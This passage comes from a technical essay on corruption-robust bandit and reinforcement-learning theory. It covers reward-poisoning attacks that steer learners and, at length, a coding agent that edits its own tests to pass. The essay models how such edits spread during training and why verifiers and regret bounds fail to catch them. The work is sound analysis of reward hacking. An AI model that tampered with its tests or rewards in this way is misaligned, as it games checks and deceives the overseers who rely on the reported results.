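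These bounds describe how regret grows, and their constants can be large. With the published value of λ, the first phase for two actions would last about 17,000 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, BARBAR would therefore choose between A and B at random throughout, for a regret of 1,500. In this example, the wider margins are the better defence, provided the learner knows the budget.

### Corruption counted on the action taken

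BARBAR relies on the adversary committing itself before the learner draws an action. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, compare this assumption with a harsher one by counting the corruption in two ways. If εₜ(a) is the change to the expected reward of action a in round t, and aₜ is the action the learner takes, then

$$C = \sum_{t} |\varepsilon_t(a_t)| \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_\infty = \sum_{t} \max_a |\varepsilon_t(a)|$$

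Strong corruption, C, counts only the corruption of the action taken in each round. Weak corruption, C∞, counts the corruption of the worst-affected action in each round, whether or not the learner took it. Lykouris, Gupta and their colleagues used C∞. C can never exceed C∞, so a guarantee in terms of C covers more adversaries than the same guarantee in terms of C∞.

Counting only the corruption on the action taken is equivalent to letting the adversary see the action first. An adversary who sees the action follows some rule, such as "if the learner uses method A, report a fail; if it uses method B, change nothing". The adversary could write down the whole rule before the learner draws its action. The learner would observe the same rewards, and the total corruption would be the same as long as only the change to the chosen action's reward counts. Conversely, an adversary who sees the action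 can carry out any rule written in advance. The weak measure instead counts the largest change in the rule in every round, even if the learner never takes the action that triggers it.

The difference is greatest for actions that the learner rarely takes. Suppose it takes some action in about 100 of 10,000 rounds. An adversary who sees each action first can wait for those rounds and falsify all of their rewards with a budget of about 100. With the same budget, an adversary who must commit beforehand can corrupt that action's reward in 100 rounds, but the learner will take the action in only about one of them.

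### Linear bandits

The gap between the two measures has an exact size in linear bandits, where d numbers describe each action and the true reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ*. Trying one action then gives information about others. Liu and colleagues proved that the best achievable regret, up to logarithmic factors, is

$$d\sqrt{T} + \min\big(dC,\ \sqrt{d}\,C_\infty\big)$$

Their algorithm, randomised phased elimination, takes as input an allowance for corruption Z, which is either dC or √d·C∞. It begins with all the actions and repeats these steps, doubling the length m of the phase each time:

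1. Find a G-optimal design for the remaining actions. This is a set of probabilities p for trying them that keeps the prediction for every remaining action reasonably accurate. Formally, if G is the average of the matrix aaᵀ under p, every remaining action b satisfies bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ d.
2. In each of the m rounds, draw an action afresh from p and observe its reward.
3. Estimate the weights by least squares from the data in this phase: $\hat\theta = (mG)^{-1}\sum_t a_t r_t$.
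4. Predict each action's reward, and drop the actions whose prediction falls short of the best one by more than

$$8\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(|\mathcal{A}|\,T/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{2Z}{m}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. The first term allows for chance and the second for corruption. As in the two-method example, the allowance for corruption shrinks as a phase gets longer. A phase costs about Z in extra regret, and there are only about log T phases.

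The factors d and √d come from the way step 3 weights the data. To predict the reward of action b, it multiplies the reward from each round with action a by bᵀG⁻¹a/m. Over the random draws, the root mean square of bᵀG⁻¹a is at most √d, but for particular actions bᵀG⁻¹a can be as large as d. An adversary who sees the action can save its budget for the rounds with the largest weights, so each unit does up to d units of damage. An adversary who commits before the draw uses up budget in every round it tries to corrupt, whichever action is drawn, so it gets only the typical weight, which is at most √d.

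Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term of the regret is 2,500 when d = 25 and T = 10,000. Strong corruption of C = 100 adds another 2,500, while weak corruption of C∞ = 100 adds 500.

A deterministic learner cannot get the better term, because the adversary can predict its next action and corrupt only that action's reward. The largest change in each round is then the change to the action taken, so C∞ equals C, and the known lower bound of order dC also applies to C∞. Several earlier elimination algorithms had this weakness because they fixed how many times to try each action instead of drawing actions at random. The attack on active arm elimination also relies on this predictability, since the algorithm tries its actions in turn.

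Knowing the budget matters more to the learner under strong corruption. When C∞ is unknown, a general conversion method achieves nearly the same bound, with an extra logarithmic factor. When C is unknown, no algorithm can have regret that grows only linearly with C at every level of corruption. Liu and colleagues describe a simple fallback, which is to assume that C is √T. Regret is then still of order √T if C is at most √T, but the guarantee worsens to order C² if C is larger. With 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so the attacker with a budget of 100 is at the limit of what this learner can tolerate.

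### When the true rewards also change

In adversarial linear bandits, the weights θ may be different in every round, and an adversary may choose them. Corruption comes on top, and the learner's regret compares its true rewards with those of the best single action. Liu and colleagues matched the rate above for weak corruption, but for strong corruption their bound was √(d³T) + dC, and they left open whether the first term could be reduced to d√T. In October 2026, Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, proved that it can. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound of

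$$d\sqrt{T} + dC$$

is the best possible, so strong corruption costs no more here than when the true rewards stay fixed.

Strong corruption was difficult to handle because a standard estimation method amplifies it. A bandit learner sees only the reward of the action it chose, so algorithms for changing rewards usually divide that reward by the probability of choosing that action. This gives rare actions more weight when they occur, which makes the estimates right on average. But when an action with a probability of 1% is chosen, each unit of corruption in its reward moves the estimate by 100. Di and Gu limit this sensitivity by replacing the inverse probability with a separate quantity for each action, its "radius", which can only increase during the run. A further term in the algorithm's objective cancels the remaining bias.

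Their algorithm requires C as an input. For a general set of actions, it also uses a grid in which the number of points grows exponentially with d, and nobody has yet found an efficient algorithm with the same bound.

### A fixed budget and a fixed rate

All these guarantees are reassuring only if C is small compared with T. If C stays at 100 while the run gets longer, the harm per round shrinks towards zero. If a fixed share η of rewards is false, C is about ηT and grows with the run. C may also grow with the run when the learner itself does the tampering.

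No cleverer algorithm can get around this in general. At η = 0.1, as the earlier calculation for Huber contamination showed, an adversary can make actions with true pass rates of 50% and 61.1% look the same. The learner cannot tell which of the two is better, so in at least one of the two possible cases it takes the worse action in at least half the rounds on average. Its regret in that case is at least

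$$\frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

or about 5.6% of T. At a rate of 1%, the formula gives about 50 for 10,000 rounds, which matches the unavoidable loss from a budget of 100. For a million rounds it gives about 5,000, while the unavoidable loss from the budget is still 50.

This worst case requires a gap no larger than η/(1−η), so with a gap of 0.3 and a rate of 1%, the regret need not grow in proportion to T. Gupta and colleagues give an upper bound of order ηT plus the usual terms for the gaps. The bound holds even if the learner doesn't know η.

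Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, studied a fixed rate in contextual bandits, where the description of each action can change from round to round. A user's details, for example, may alter which article is best to recommend. After the learner acts, a coin with probability η decides whether the adversary may replace the reward. The adversary sees the situation and the action, and may even choose the situations. For η below one half, Chen and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm with regret of order

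$$\sigma\,\eta\,\sqrt{K\log(1/\eta)}\;T$$

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. Here σ is the size of the ordinary noise in the rewards. Earlier methods also paid for the full range R of the true rewards, which can be far larger. When a robot arm moves, for instance, some actions may need enormously more torque than others even though the outcome of each is quite predictable. Their algorithm alternates between fitting a linear rule to the data and reweighting the data to reduce the influence of points that fit badly, without letting it ignore any direction in which the features vary.

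The guarantee holds only if a coin flip determines which rewards the adversary can falsify. If the adversary could choose them itself, it could concentrate on cases with a rare feature, as in Kearns and Li's construction. Chen and colleagues show that the error in linear regression then grows with R, however small the noise is. Early in training, the coding agent's test edits are a rare feature of this kind.

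### What it costs to steer a learner

The regret bounds limit the harm any adversary can do. Researchers who study attacks ask how little corruption an adversary needs to control an ordinary learner. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, consider an attacker who sits between the world and the learner, sees each action and its true reward, and wants the learner to take a particular inferior action almost all the time. The attacker doesn't know the true average rewards in advance.

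An attacker who wants the learner to choose a target action needs much less corruption to lower the rewards of the other actions than to raise the target's. If the attacker raises the target's rewards and the attack works, the learner takes the target action in nearly every round, and the attacker has to corrupt the reward each time. If the attacker lowers the other rewards instead, the learner seldom tries those actions, so the attacker seldom has to intervene. Good bandit algorithms try apparently inferior actions only about log T times in T rounds, so the total corruption needed is also only about log T.

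Since the attacker doesn't know the true averages, it keeps running averages and lowers a reward just enough to hold each rival below the target by a safety margin. Jun and colleagues proved that this works against two popular algorithms. Epsilon-greedy usually takes the action with the best average and occasionally explores at random. If its exploration declines in proportion to 1/t, the total cost of the attack is of order

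$$\Big(\sum_{a} \Delta_a\Big)\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$$

ignoring smaller factors, where the gaps Δ are those between the target and the better actions and σ is again the size of the noise. The other algorithm, UCB (short for upper confidence bound), takes the action with the highest sum of its average and a bonus for having few tries. The cost of attacking it is of order (ΣΔ + σK) log T.

The attacker with a budget of 100 can make the learner choose the worse method, B, in almost every round. In the version of UCB that Jun and colleagues attack, the bonus for pass-or-fail rewards is 1.5√(ln t / n) for a method tried n times in t rounds. Suppose the attacker uses a cruder attack than theirs and turns every pass by A into a fail. A's average is then 0, so the learner tries A again only when its bonus exceeds B's average of 0.6 plus B's small bonus. That happens about 50 times in 10,000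 rounds. The attack uses about 45 units, and the learner chooses B in the other 9,950 rounds. Extending the run to a million rounds would raise the total only to about 76 units.

Algorithms designed for adversarial rewards are also vulnerable to this attack, though the attacker must corrupt the rewards more. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), if a learner's regret over T rounds grows like T^α, an attacker can make it choose the target action in all but about T^α rounds, with expected total corruption of the same order. For an algorithm with regret of order √T, both quantities are about 100 in a run of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

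Robust algorithms make steering much more expensive. Keeping a learner on an action with gap Δ for nearly the whole run causes a regret of about ΔT. If the algorithm guarantees regret of order KC, the attacker needs a budget of at least order ΔT/K, which grows with T instead of log T. (For BARBAR, that budget is the weak measure.)

### Which decision processes an outsider can poison

Some problems resist attacks that use little corruption, even when the learner takes no precautions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) identifies such problems among linear Markov decision processes, in which the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state depend linearly on known features of the state and action. The attacker chooses a target policy. The process is attackable if the attacker can make any learner whose average regret goes to zero follow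 that policy in nearly all of T episodes, using total corruption that grows more slowly than T.

To decide whether this is possible, they look for a false reward function that meets three conditions:

- At every state the target policy visits, the target action is better than every other action by at least ε, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones.
- The rewards for the target actions are unchanged, so the attacker pays nothing when the learner obeys.
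- The weights in the false reward function stay within the size limit that applies to true ones.

Finding the largest ε is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. The process is attackable if and only if the largest ε is positive. Otherwise, the total corruption needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to T, even against a standard learner with no special defences.

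The structure of the reward can prevent an attack, as an example with one state shows. Suppose each action's reward is its feature value multiplied by an unknown weight of 0.6. The target action has a feature value of 0.5 and a reward of 0.3, and the better action has a feature value of 1 and a reward of 0.6. Leaving the target's reward at 0.3 fixes the weight at 0.6, so no linear false reward function can make the better action look worse than the target. If each action had its own feature, as in an ordinary bandit, the attacker could lower one reward without affecting the other.

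Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the criterion on three simulated control tasks: Half-Cheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. The tasks are not linear, so the researchers first trained a model to find features that make them approximately linear. For each task they collected 100 versions that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. Judged by the learner's final policy, the attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. The same task could fall into either class depending on which features the training found. The classification therefore applies to a particular representation of a task, and the researchers say it may not carry over to the original, non-linear environment.

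## What changes when the learner's own actions cause the corruption

A coding agent that edits its tests produces false rewards itself, without an outside attacker. The guarantees for corrupted data may not protect such a learner, for three reasons. The share of false rewards changes with the policy, nothing limits their total, and a low error rate on past data is weak evidence about the policy that training produces next. Each of these reasons faces a serious objection.

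### The corruption rate changes with the policy

Theorems about a fixed share of corrupted data take η as given, but in the coding example η depends on what the agent does. Its correct solutions, wrong solutions and edits earn average observed rewards of 0.95, 0.05 and 1.00. The simplest model of training is the replicator equation, which comes from the study of natural selection. If pᵢ is the share of behaviour i, rᵢ its average observed reward and r̄ the average over all attempts, then

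$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i(t) \propto p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}$$

Time t is the step size multiplied by the number of training steps. Rad and colleagues derive this equation for small steps, each penalized for moving away from the current policy.

| Time t | Correct | Wrong | Edits | Attempts that pass | False verdicts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 6.0% | 0.88 |
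| 2 | 88.8% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| 6.9 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 95.0% | 7.2% | 0.00 |
| 20 | 95.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 95.2% | 9.1% | −0.05 |
| 50 | 83.1% | 0.0% | 16.9% | 95.8% | 21.0% | −0.05 |
| 82 | 49.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% | 97.5% | 52.6% | −0.05 |
| 150 | 3.2% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | −0.05 |

The ratio of wrong to correct solutions falls quickly, as e^(−0.9t), so accuracy rises at first and peaks at almost 98%. The ratio of edits to correct solutions grows slowly, as e^(0.05t). Edits start out 60 times rarer than correct solutions, so the two become equally common at t = ln(60)/0.05, or about 82, and edits are the majority after that.

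The verifier itself never changes, but J does, because J depends on which bad responses the agent produces. At the start nearly all of them are wrong solutions, which the tests usually catch. Later nearly all are edits, which the tests never catch. If g is the share of correct solutions, the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = g\,(1-g)\,J$$

so accuracy peaks at the moment J reaches zero. Someone who measured J = 0.88 before training and treated it as constant would have expected accuracy to approach 100%.

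The pass rate rises throughout, so it can't serve as a warning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved a general version of this. If a training record contains every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, but no information about correctness beyond the verdicts, its probability distribution is the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. A person who reads the responses and recognises an edit is using information from outside that record.

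J can also fall without any tampering. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier with no answer key that rejected 68% of bad responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning, and they hypothesize that verifiers with an answer key could show the same decline during training.

One objection to the first premise is that the replicator equation differs from GRPO. In the idealised form of GRPO that Rad and colleagues study, each behaviour has its own parameter, and the update to that parameter is proportional to the behaviour's share of attempts. The parameters for common behaviours therefore change faster than those for rare ones. In the coding agent example, edits first fall to under 2 in 10,000 attempts because correct solutions are so much more common. Edits still take over eventually, but this takes hundreds of times longer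 than in the table, and a real training run would probably stop long before then.

The objection shows that the takeover time in the table is not a forecast. It is less reassuring about the direction of change, because a language model's behaviours share parameters. An update that makes one response more likely also affects the others, and may make edits more likely even when the agent seldom produces them.

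### When correct solutions always pass

In the table, edits slowly take over only because 5% of correct solutions fail. If every correct solution passed, correct solutions and edits would both earn 1.00, and their ratio would stay at 60 to 1. Wrong solutions would disappear, accuracy would settle at 98.4%, and J would fall to zero but no further. This seems to mean that a designer who removes false negatives need not worry about a rare exploit.

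Moya and colleagues studied exactly this case, but with parameters that the behaviours share. Their model follows the gradient of the average observed reward. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, and let q be the share of accepted errors among all passes. They proved that q grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

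The first term, called leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative. For given gradients, it increases with q because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of passes.

If each of the three behaviours has its own parameter, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. The share of passes that are edits then grows only if it is already more than half, so a rare exploit becomes rarer. Sharing parameters between behaviours can lower that threshold. In contextual bandits simulated by Moya and colleagues, accuracy improved when accepted errors started at 10% of passes, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to rules, using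 a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The examples used to prepare the model for this training included 30% correct responses and 30% accepted errors. By the end, 99.4% of its answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

The reassuring case also assumes that the agent can choose to solve the task correctly, but on a hard task it can only try. Suppose its honest attempts stay at 60 correct for every 39 wrong however long it trains. Even if every correct solution passes, an honest attempt then passes about 63% of the time, while an edit always passes. The ratio of edits to honest attempts grows as e^(0.37t), so edits become as common as honest attempts at t ≈ 12. The danger from a rare exploit therefore depends on how often honest work earns a reward, and false negatives are only one reason why honest work may go unrewarded.

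### No budget limits the total

The second premise is that the corruption budget C stays small compared with T, since otherwise the regret bounds are not useful. This may be reasonable for an outside attacker, because each false click or altered record takes some effort. But when the agent itself tampers, C depends on its policy. Leaving aside the tests' ordinary errors, each edit adds 1 to strong corruption and other attempts add nothing, so C is the number of edits.

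If 10,000 attempts take the agent from t = 0 to t = 200 in the replicator model, about 5,900 of them are edits. The agent exceeds 100 edits, the earlier attacker's whole budget, within roughly the first 2,000 attempts. After the takeover, nearly every attempt adds one to C, so C grows roughly in proportion to T.

Weak corruption, C∞, is even less helpful, because it adds up the largest corruption of any action in each round, whether or not the learner takes that action. The option to edit is available in every round and would inflate the reward by 1, so C∞ equals T even for an agent that never edits. A regret bound of order T is uninformative, because a learner cannot lose more than 1 per round anyway.

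Wider margins of error do not help either. The robust version of elimination adds C/n to the margin of an action it has tried n times, where C is the allowance for corruption. All n of those rewards are corrupted, so C must be at least n. This widens the margin by at least 1, the full range of the rewards, so the learner can never eliminate any action.

### Does a strong adversary already cover tampering?

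A theorist could reply that the second premise leaves out a case the theory already handles. Under strong corruption, the adversary sees the action before it changes the reward, so it can follow the rule "If the learner edits the tests, report a pass; otherwise change nothing." The proofs hold whether the rule describes the agent's surroundings or an opponent's plan. Every guarantee against strong corruption therefore holds for the coding agent.

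The reply is correct, but the guarantee doesn't help here, because it limits regret in terms of the number of edits, which is what the designer wants to limit. Each edit adds 1 to C and also adds 1 to regret, because the agent could have solved the task instead, so regret is at least C. An agent that edits its tests in all T rounds has a regret of T and a corruption of T, which satisfies any bound of the form "regret is at most a constant times C" if the constant is at least 1.

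Something outside the learner can restore a real budget. If an engineer notices the edits after the first 100 and makes the test files read-only, C stops at 100 and the bounds become meaningful again from then on. The protection comes from the engineer, and the theorem can only be used to calculate the harm caused by the delay.

### Errors on past data and errors under the next policy

The third premise concerns guarantees of low average error, which hold for the distribution that supplied the data. Suppose a reward model, trained on past attempts, is wrong with probability error(D) on that distribution D. A new policy π produces cases with a different distribution D_π. The two error rates satisfy

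$$\text{error}(D_\pi) \;\le\; \kappa\cdot \text{error}(D), \qquad \kappa = \max_x \frac{D_\pi(x)}{D(x)}$$

The bound is exact when the policy raises the frequency of exactly the cases where the reward model is wrong. A 1% error on the data can therefore become a 100% error under a policy that visits those cases 100 times as often. In the table, edits are 97 times as common at t = 150 as at the start, so the earlier hypothesis whose only error is approving every edit would go from 1% wrong to 97% wrong.

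An unrelated change in the distribution of cases might raise or lower the share that are faulty, but optimisation shifts the distribution towards cases where the observed reward is too high. This can happen without training the agent. Suppose a reward model has learned the observed averages, so it scores edits at 1.00 and correct solutions at 0.95. The agent makes 100 attempts at each task and submits the one with the highest score, so it submits an edit whenever at least one attempt is an edit. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being an edit, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

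The KL penalty is one way to resist this, because it limits κ. With penalty weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each behaviour by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For rewards r between 0 and 1, κ is then at most e^(1/β). The error can therefore grow by a factor of at most 2.7 when β is 1 and 22,000 when β is 0.1.

The formula is the replicator solution with t = 1/β, so the table also shows where training would settle for each penalty weight β. Setting β to about 0.145 would hold the coding agent at its peak accuracy of almost 98%, while setting it to 0.01 would let edits reach 71%. The penalty can therefore stop the third premise from holding in this example. But the designer has to choose β without seeing true rewards, and a smaller β always gives higher observed rewards.

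The other obvious defence is to collect new data from each new policy and train the reward model again.

### Learning from a distribution that reacts

A theory of repeated retraining already exists for predictions that affect what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default likelier. They replace the fixed distribution D with a map D(θ), the distribution that results when someone puts the model with parameters θ to use. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk,

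$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\,\ell(z;\theta)\,]$$

where ℓ is the loss of the model on the data point z. The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the prediction and the data.

Retraining holds one of the two fixed. It collects data from D(θₖ), finds the parameters that do best on those data, puts them to use as θₖ₊₁, and repeats. If this process settles down, it reaches a performatively stable model, one that does best on the data it gives rise to. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it settles if the distribution does not react too strongly. Let τ be the sensitivity, meaning the largest shift in the distribution per unit change in the parameters. Let m measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum (strong convexity) and L how fast its gradient can change (smoothness). Retraining converges if

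$$\tau < \frac{m}{L}$$

and it can fail if any of these conditions does. In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half, and 1 if it is below. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

A stable model need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads is ½ + μx + τθx, where x is +1 or −1 and the model predicts ½ + θx. With μ and τ both 0.2, retraining settles at θ = 0.25, but the performative risk is lowest at θ = 0.33. The more extreme prediction has lower risk because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

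Perdomo and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning fits this framework, since the policy determines which states and actions appear in the data. The theory therefore addresses the third premise and gives conditions for coping with it, but it assumes that the data are accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a route recommended as the fastest that becomes congested because many drivers take it. The prediction changes the traffic, and the new travel times are real. When an agent edits its tests, by contrast, the test results change but the program is as wrong as before. New data then help only if their labels come from a more reliable source than the verifier.

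In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let the policy change the rewards and transition probabilities. They call a policy stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, and prove that retraining with a regularisation term converges to such a policy under assumptions about how the environment reacts. A stable policy can still be one that tampers with its reward. Suppose an agent permanently disables the tests that determine its reward, so every later submission passes. No other policy can then earn more, so the policy that disabled the tests is stable.

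The definition allows this because alternative policies are evaluated in the environment that the current policy has created. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) notes that an alternative policy does not benefit from its own effect on the environment. An agent that left the tests alone would face working tests, but the comparison does not include them.

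Mandal also shows how much harder the problem is when the policy affects transitions as well as rewards. A learner that randomises over policies can always reach local stability, however abruptly the environment reacts. Local stability weights each state by how often the current policies visit it, so it can miss improvements in states they seldom reach. Global stability includes those improvements but requires an assumption about how much the transitions can vary. Even with that assumption, a learner that observes only its own trajectories cannot in general reach global stability exactly.

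*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) comes closest to combining a reactive environment with false data. Its method retrains on data in which an adversary has corrupted a share ε, as in Huber contamination. The environment depends on the policy, but ε is fixed, so the model does not cover corruption caused by the learner's own actions.

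### When inflation stays below the gap

There is a condition under which a learner can cope with corruption that depends on its own actions and has no fixed budget. It limits the error in each action's reward according to how bad the action is. If r*(a) is the true average reward of action a, r(a) the observed average, and Δ(a) the gap to the best action a*, the condition is

$$\lvert r(a) - r^*(a)\rvert \;\le\; \rho\,\Delta(a), \qquad \rho < 1$$

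The best action has a gap of zero, so its reward must be accurate. For any other action,

$$r(a) \;\le\; r^*(a) + \rho\,\Delta(a) \;=\; r^*(a^*) - (1-\rho)\,\Delta(a)$$

so the best action still looks best, and at least a share 1 − ρ of every gap remains visible. If an action's true reward is 0.3 below the best and ρ is 0.5, tampering can add at most 0.15.

For a bandit with separate actions and fixed averages, an ordinary algorithm with no correction for corruption is enough. The observed gaps are at least (1−ρ)Δ, so the algorithm needs on the order of log(T)/((1−ρ)Δ)² tries to rule out an action. With ρ = 0.5, that is up to four times the usual number.

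Liu, Yin and Wang (2023) introduced the condition in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* for a related problem, in which the rewards are genuine but the learner wrongly assumes that they are exactly linear in the features. They reasoned that accuracy matters most near the best action, and a learner can tolerate larger errors about actions it should avoid anyway. An error of the same size everywhere is far more damaging. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reports bounds for a uniform error ε that contain a term of order ε√d·T, where d is the number of features and T is the length of the run, so the regret can grow in proportion to T.

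Liu and colleagues connected this condition to corruption budgets. Their algebra also applies to tampering, with a slightly different ρ. It starts with any algorithm whose regret is at most c₁√T + c₂C under strong corruption.

1. The corruption in each round is at most ρ times the gap of the action taken. Summing over the rounds gives C ≤ ρ · Regret.
2. Substituting this into the guarantee gives Regret ≤ c₁√T + c₂ρ · Regret.
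3. If c₂ρ is below 1, moving the last term to the left gives

$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; \frac{c_1\sqrt{T}}{1 - c_2\,\rho}$$

C has disappeared from the bound. Corruption still depends on the policy, but a learner that improves also reduces the corruption it causes.

The derivation has a gap, because the algorithm needs an allowance for C before it starts, and its guarantee holds only if that allowance is large enough. Liu and colleagues close this gap by choosing an allowance Z equal to ρ(c₁√T + c₂Z) plus a margin for chance and for a single round. Suppose the corruption exceeded Z at some point. The guarantee held until just before then, so regret was at most c₁√T + c₂Z, and corruption was at most ρ times that. The margin covers the one remaining round, so the corruption cannot exceed Z.

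For linear bandits c₂ is of order d, so this argument requires ρ to be below about 1/d. Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm that tolerates ρ up to order 1/√d, and proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. This disproved a conjecture of Liu, Yin and Wang that an algorithm could tolerate some constant ρ regardless of the number of features. The proof that their algorithm works requires ρ ≤ 1/(64√d), or about 0.003 for 25 features.

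A learner can fail even when the best action still looks best. In the example behind the limit, one of 3T actions is better than the rest, and the actions' feature vectors are nearly at right angles. Without distortion, each inferior action would earn a small reward that helps reveal the direction of the best one. A distortion of roughly √(log T/d) times the gap removes this information by making every inferior action earn zero on average. The learner then has to find the best action by trying all 3T one at a time, and it has only T rounds.

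For Markov decision processes, the condition applies to whole policies. The total error along a policy's path may be at most ρ times how far the policy falls short of the best one. In processes that are approximately linear under good policies, Liu and colleagues obtained regret of order √T when ρ is below about 1/(dH), where H is the number of steps in an episode.

### Why test editing violates the condition

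The tests' ordinary errors lower the observed reward of a correct solution to 0.95. The backward correction accounts for these errors by subtracting 0.05 from each reward and dividing by 0.9. Correct solutions then average 1 and wrong ones 0, which match their true rewards, but edits average 1.06. Because edits have a true reward of 0 and a gap of 1, ρ would have to be at least 1.06. When ρ is above 1, the best action may not look best, and here edits look better than correct solutions.

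The same is true of any tampering that raises the observed reward to its maximum. If the maximum is 1, such an action inflates the reward by 1 − r*(a). No true reward exceeds 1, so this inflation is at least the gap, r*(a*) − r*(a). The required ρ is therefore at least 1 for any such action. This is why the robot that short-circuits its sensor in the shower violates the condition.

Milder inflation can satisfy the condition. If flattering a human rater adds 0.1 to the observed reward of an answer whose true reward is 0.3 below the best, ρ is a third. The coding agent would also meet the condition if, for example, a separate check made half of its edits fail. After the same correction, the edits' reward would average 0.5, so ρ would be 0.5, and in the replicator model the edits would die out along with the wrong solutions. For these three behaviours, the turning point is an edit pass rate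 of 95%, the rate at which correct solutions pass.

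## Why no learner succeeds if any state's reward may be false

The gap condition protects a learner by limiting how far the reward of a bad action can rise. Everitt and colleagues proved that without such a limit, every learner risks at least half of the worst possible regret. They also proved that two natural kinds of learner can fail almost completely when only two states have false rewards.

### The corrupt reward decision process

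The model behind both results is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Each state s has a true reward r*(s) between 0 and 1 and its own corruption function c, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

$$r(s) = c_s\big(r^*(s)\big)$$

In an uncorrupted state, c leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower that short-circuits the robot's sensor, c returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The learner always observes its state and the reward r(s), but never the true reward r*(s). Regret again means lost true reward.

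A corruption function describes tampering better than a corrupted sample does, because the false reward is attached to a state and the learner decides how often to visit that state. When the policy changes, the corruption rate η changes with it, but the corruption function stays the same. There is also no limit on the total number of corrupted rewards.

The ordinary Markov decision process assumes that nothing the agent does can corrupt its feedback. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption, and in *REALab* they built a simulated world without it. Two blocks on the floor store the current reward as the distance between them. If the agent pushes one block, the reading is wrong until the program writes the next reward, but pushing the other makes all later readings wrong too. The observed reward therefore depends on the state that results from the agent's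 action, including the positions of the blocks. They report that a standard reward-maximising agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples it was supposed to collect.

A coding agent fits the same description if its state includes the contents of the test files. An agent that edits the tests moves to a state where c returns 1 for any program. The model also covers the boat in the lagoon, where the reward process works as built. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "tampering" more narrowly, for influence on the reward process itself, and would exclude the boat.

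### Every world has a mirror image

The first theorem assumes that the true rewards and the corruption functions could be anything at all. A world w is one particular combination of them, together with the transition probabilities. For every policy π and every number of rounds T,

$$\max_{w}\,\text{Regret}(w,\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'}\max_{w}\,\text{Regret}(w,\pi')$$

The right-hand side is half the largest regret that any policy can have in any possible world. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after older results showing that no algorithm beats any other across all possible problems.

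The proof pairs each world w with a mirror world w̄, where the true rewards are reversed and the corruption hides the reversal:

$$\bar r^*(s) = 1 - r^*(s), \qquad \bar c_s(x) = c_s(1-x)$$

1. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, because the two reversals cancel: c̄ applied to 1 − r*(s) gives c applied to r*(s).
2. The learner therefore gets the same evidence in both worlds and acts in the same way, with the same probabilities. In each round, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If its expected total is G in w, its total in w̄ is T − G.
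3. Let M be the highest expected total that any policy can reach in w, and m the lowest. The policy that does worst in w does best in w̄, where it earns T − m.
4. The learner's regret is M − G in w and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in w̄. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
5. M − m is the largest regret that any policy can have in w. Choosing the world where it is greatest gives the theorem.

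When any state's reward may be false, two possible truths that a learner cannot tell apart can be exact opposites. For fixed samples, and in the lower bound of *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), the share of false data limits how much two such truths can differ.

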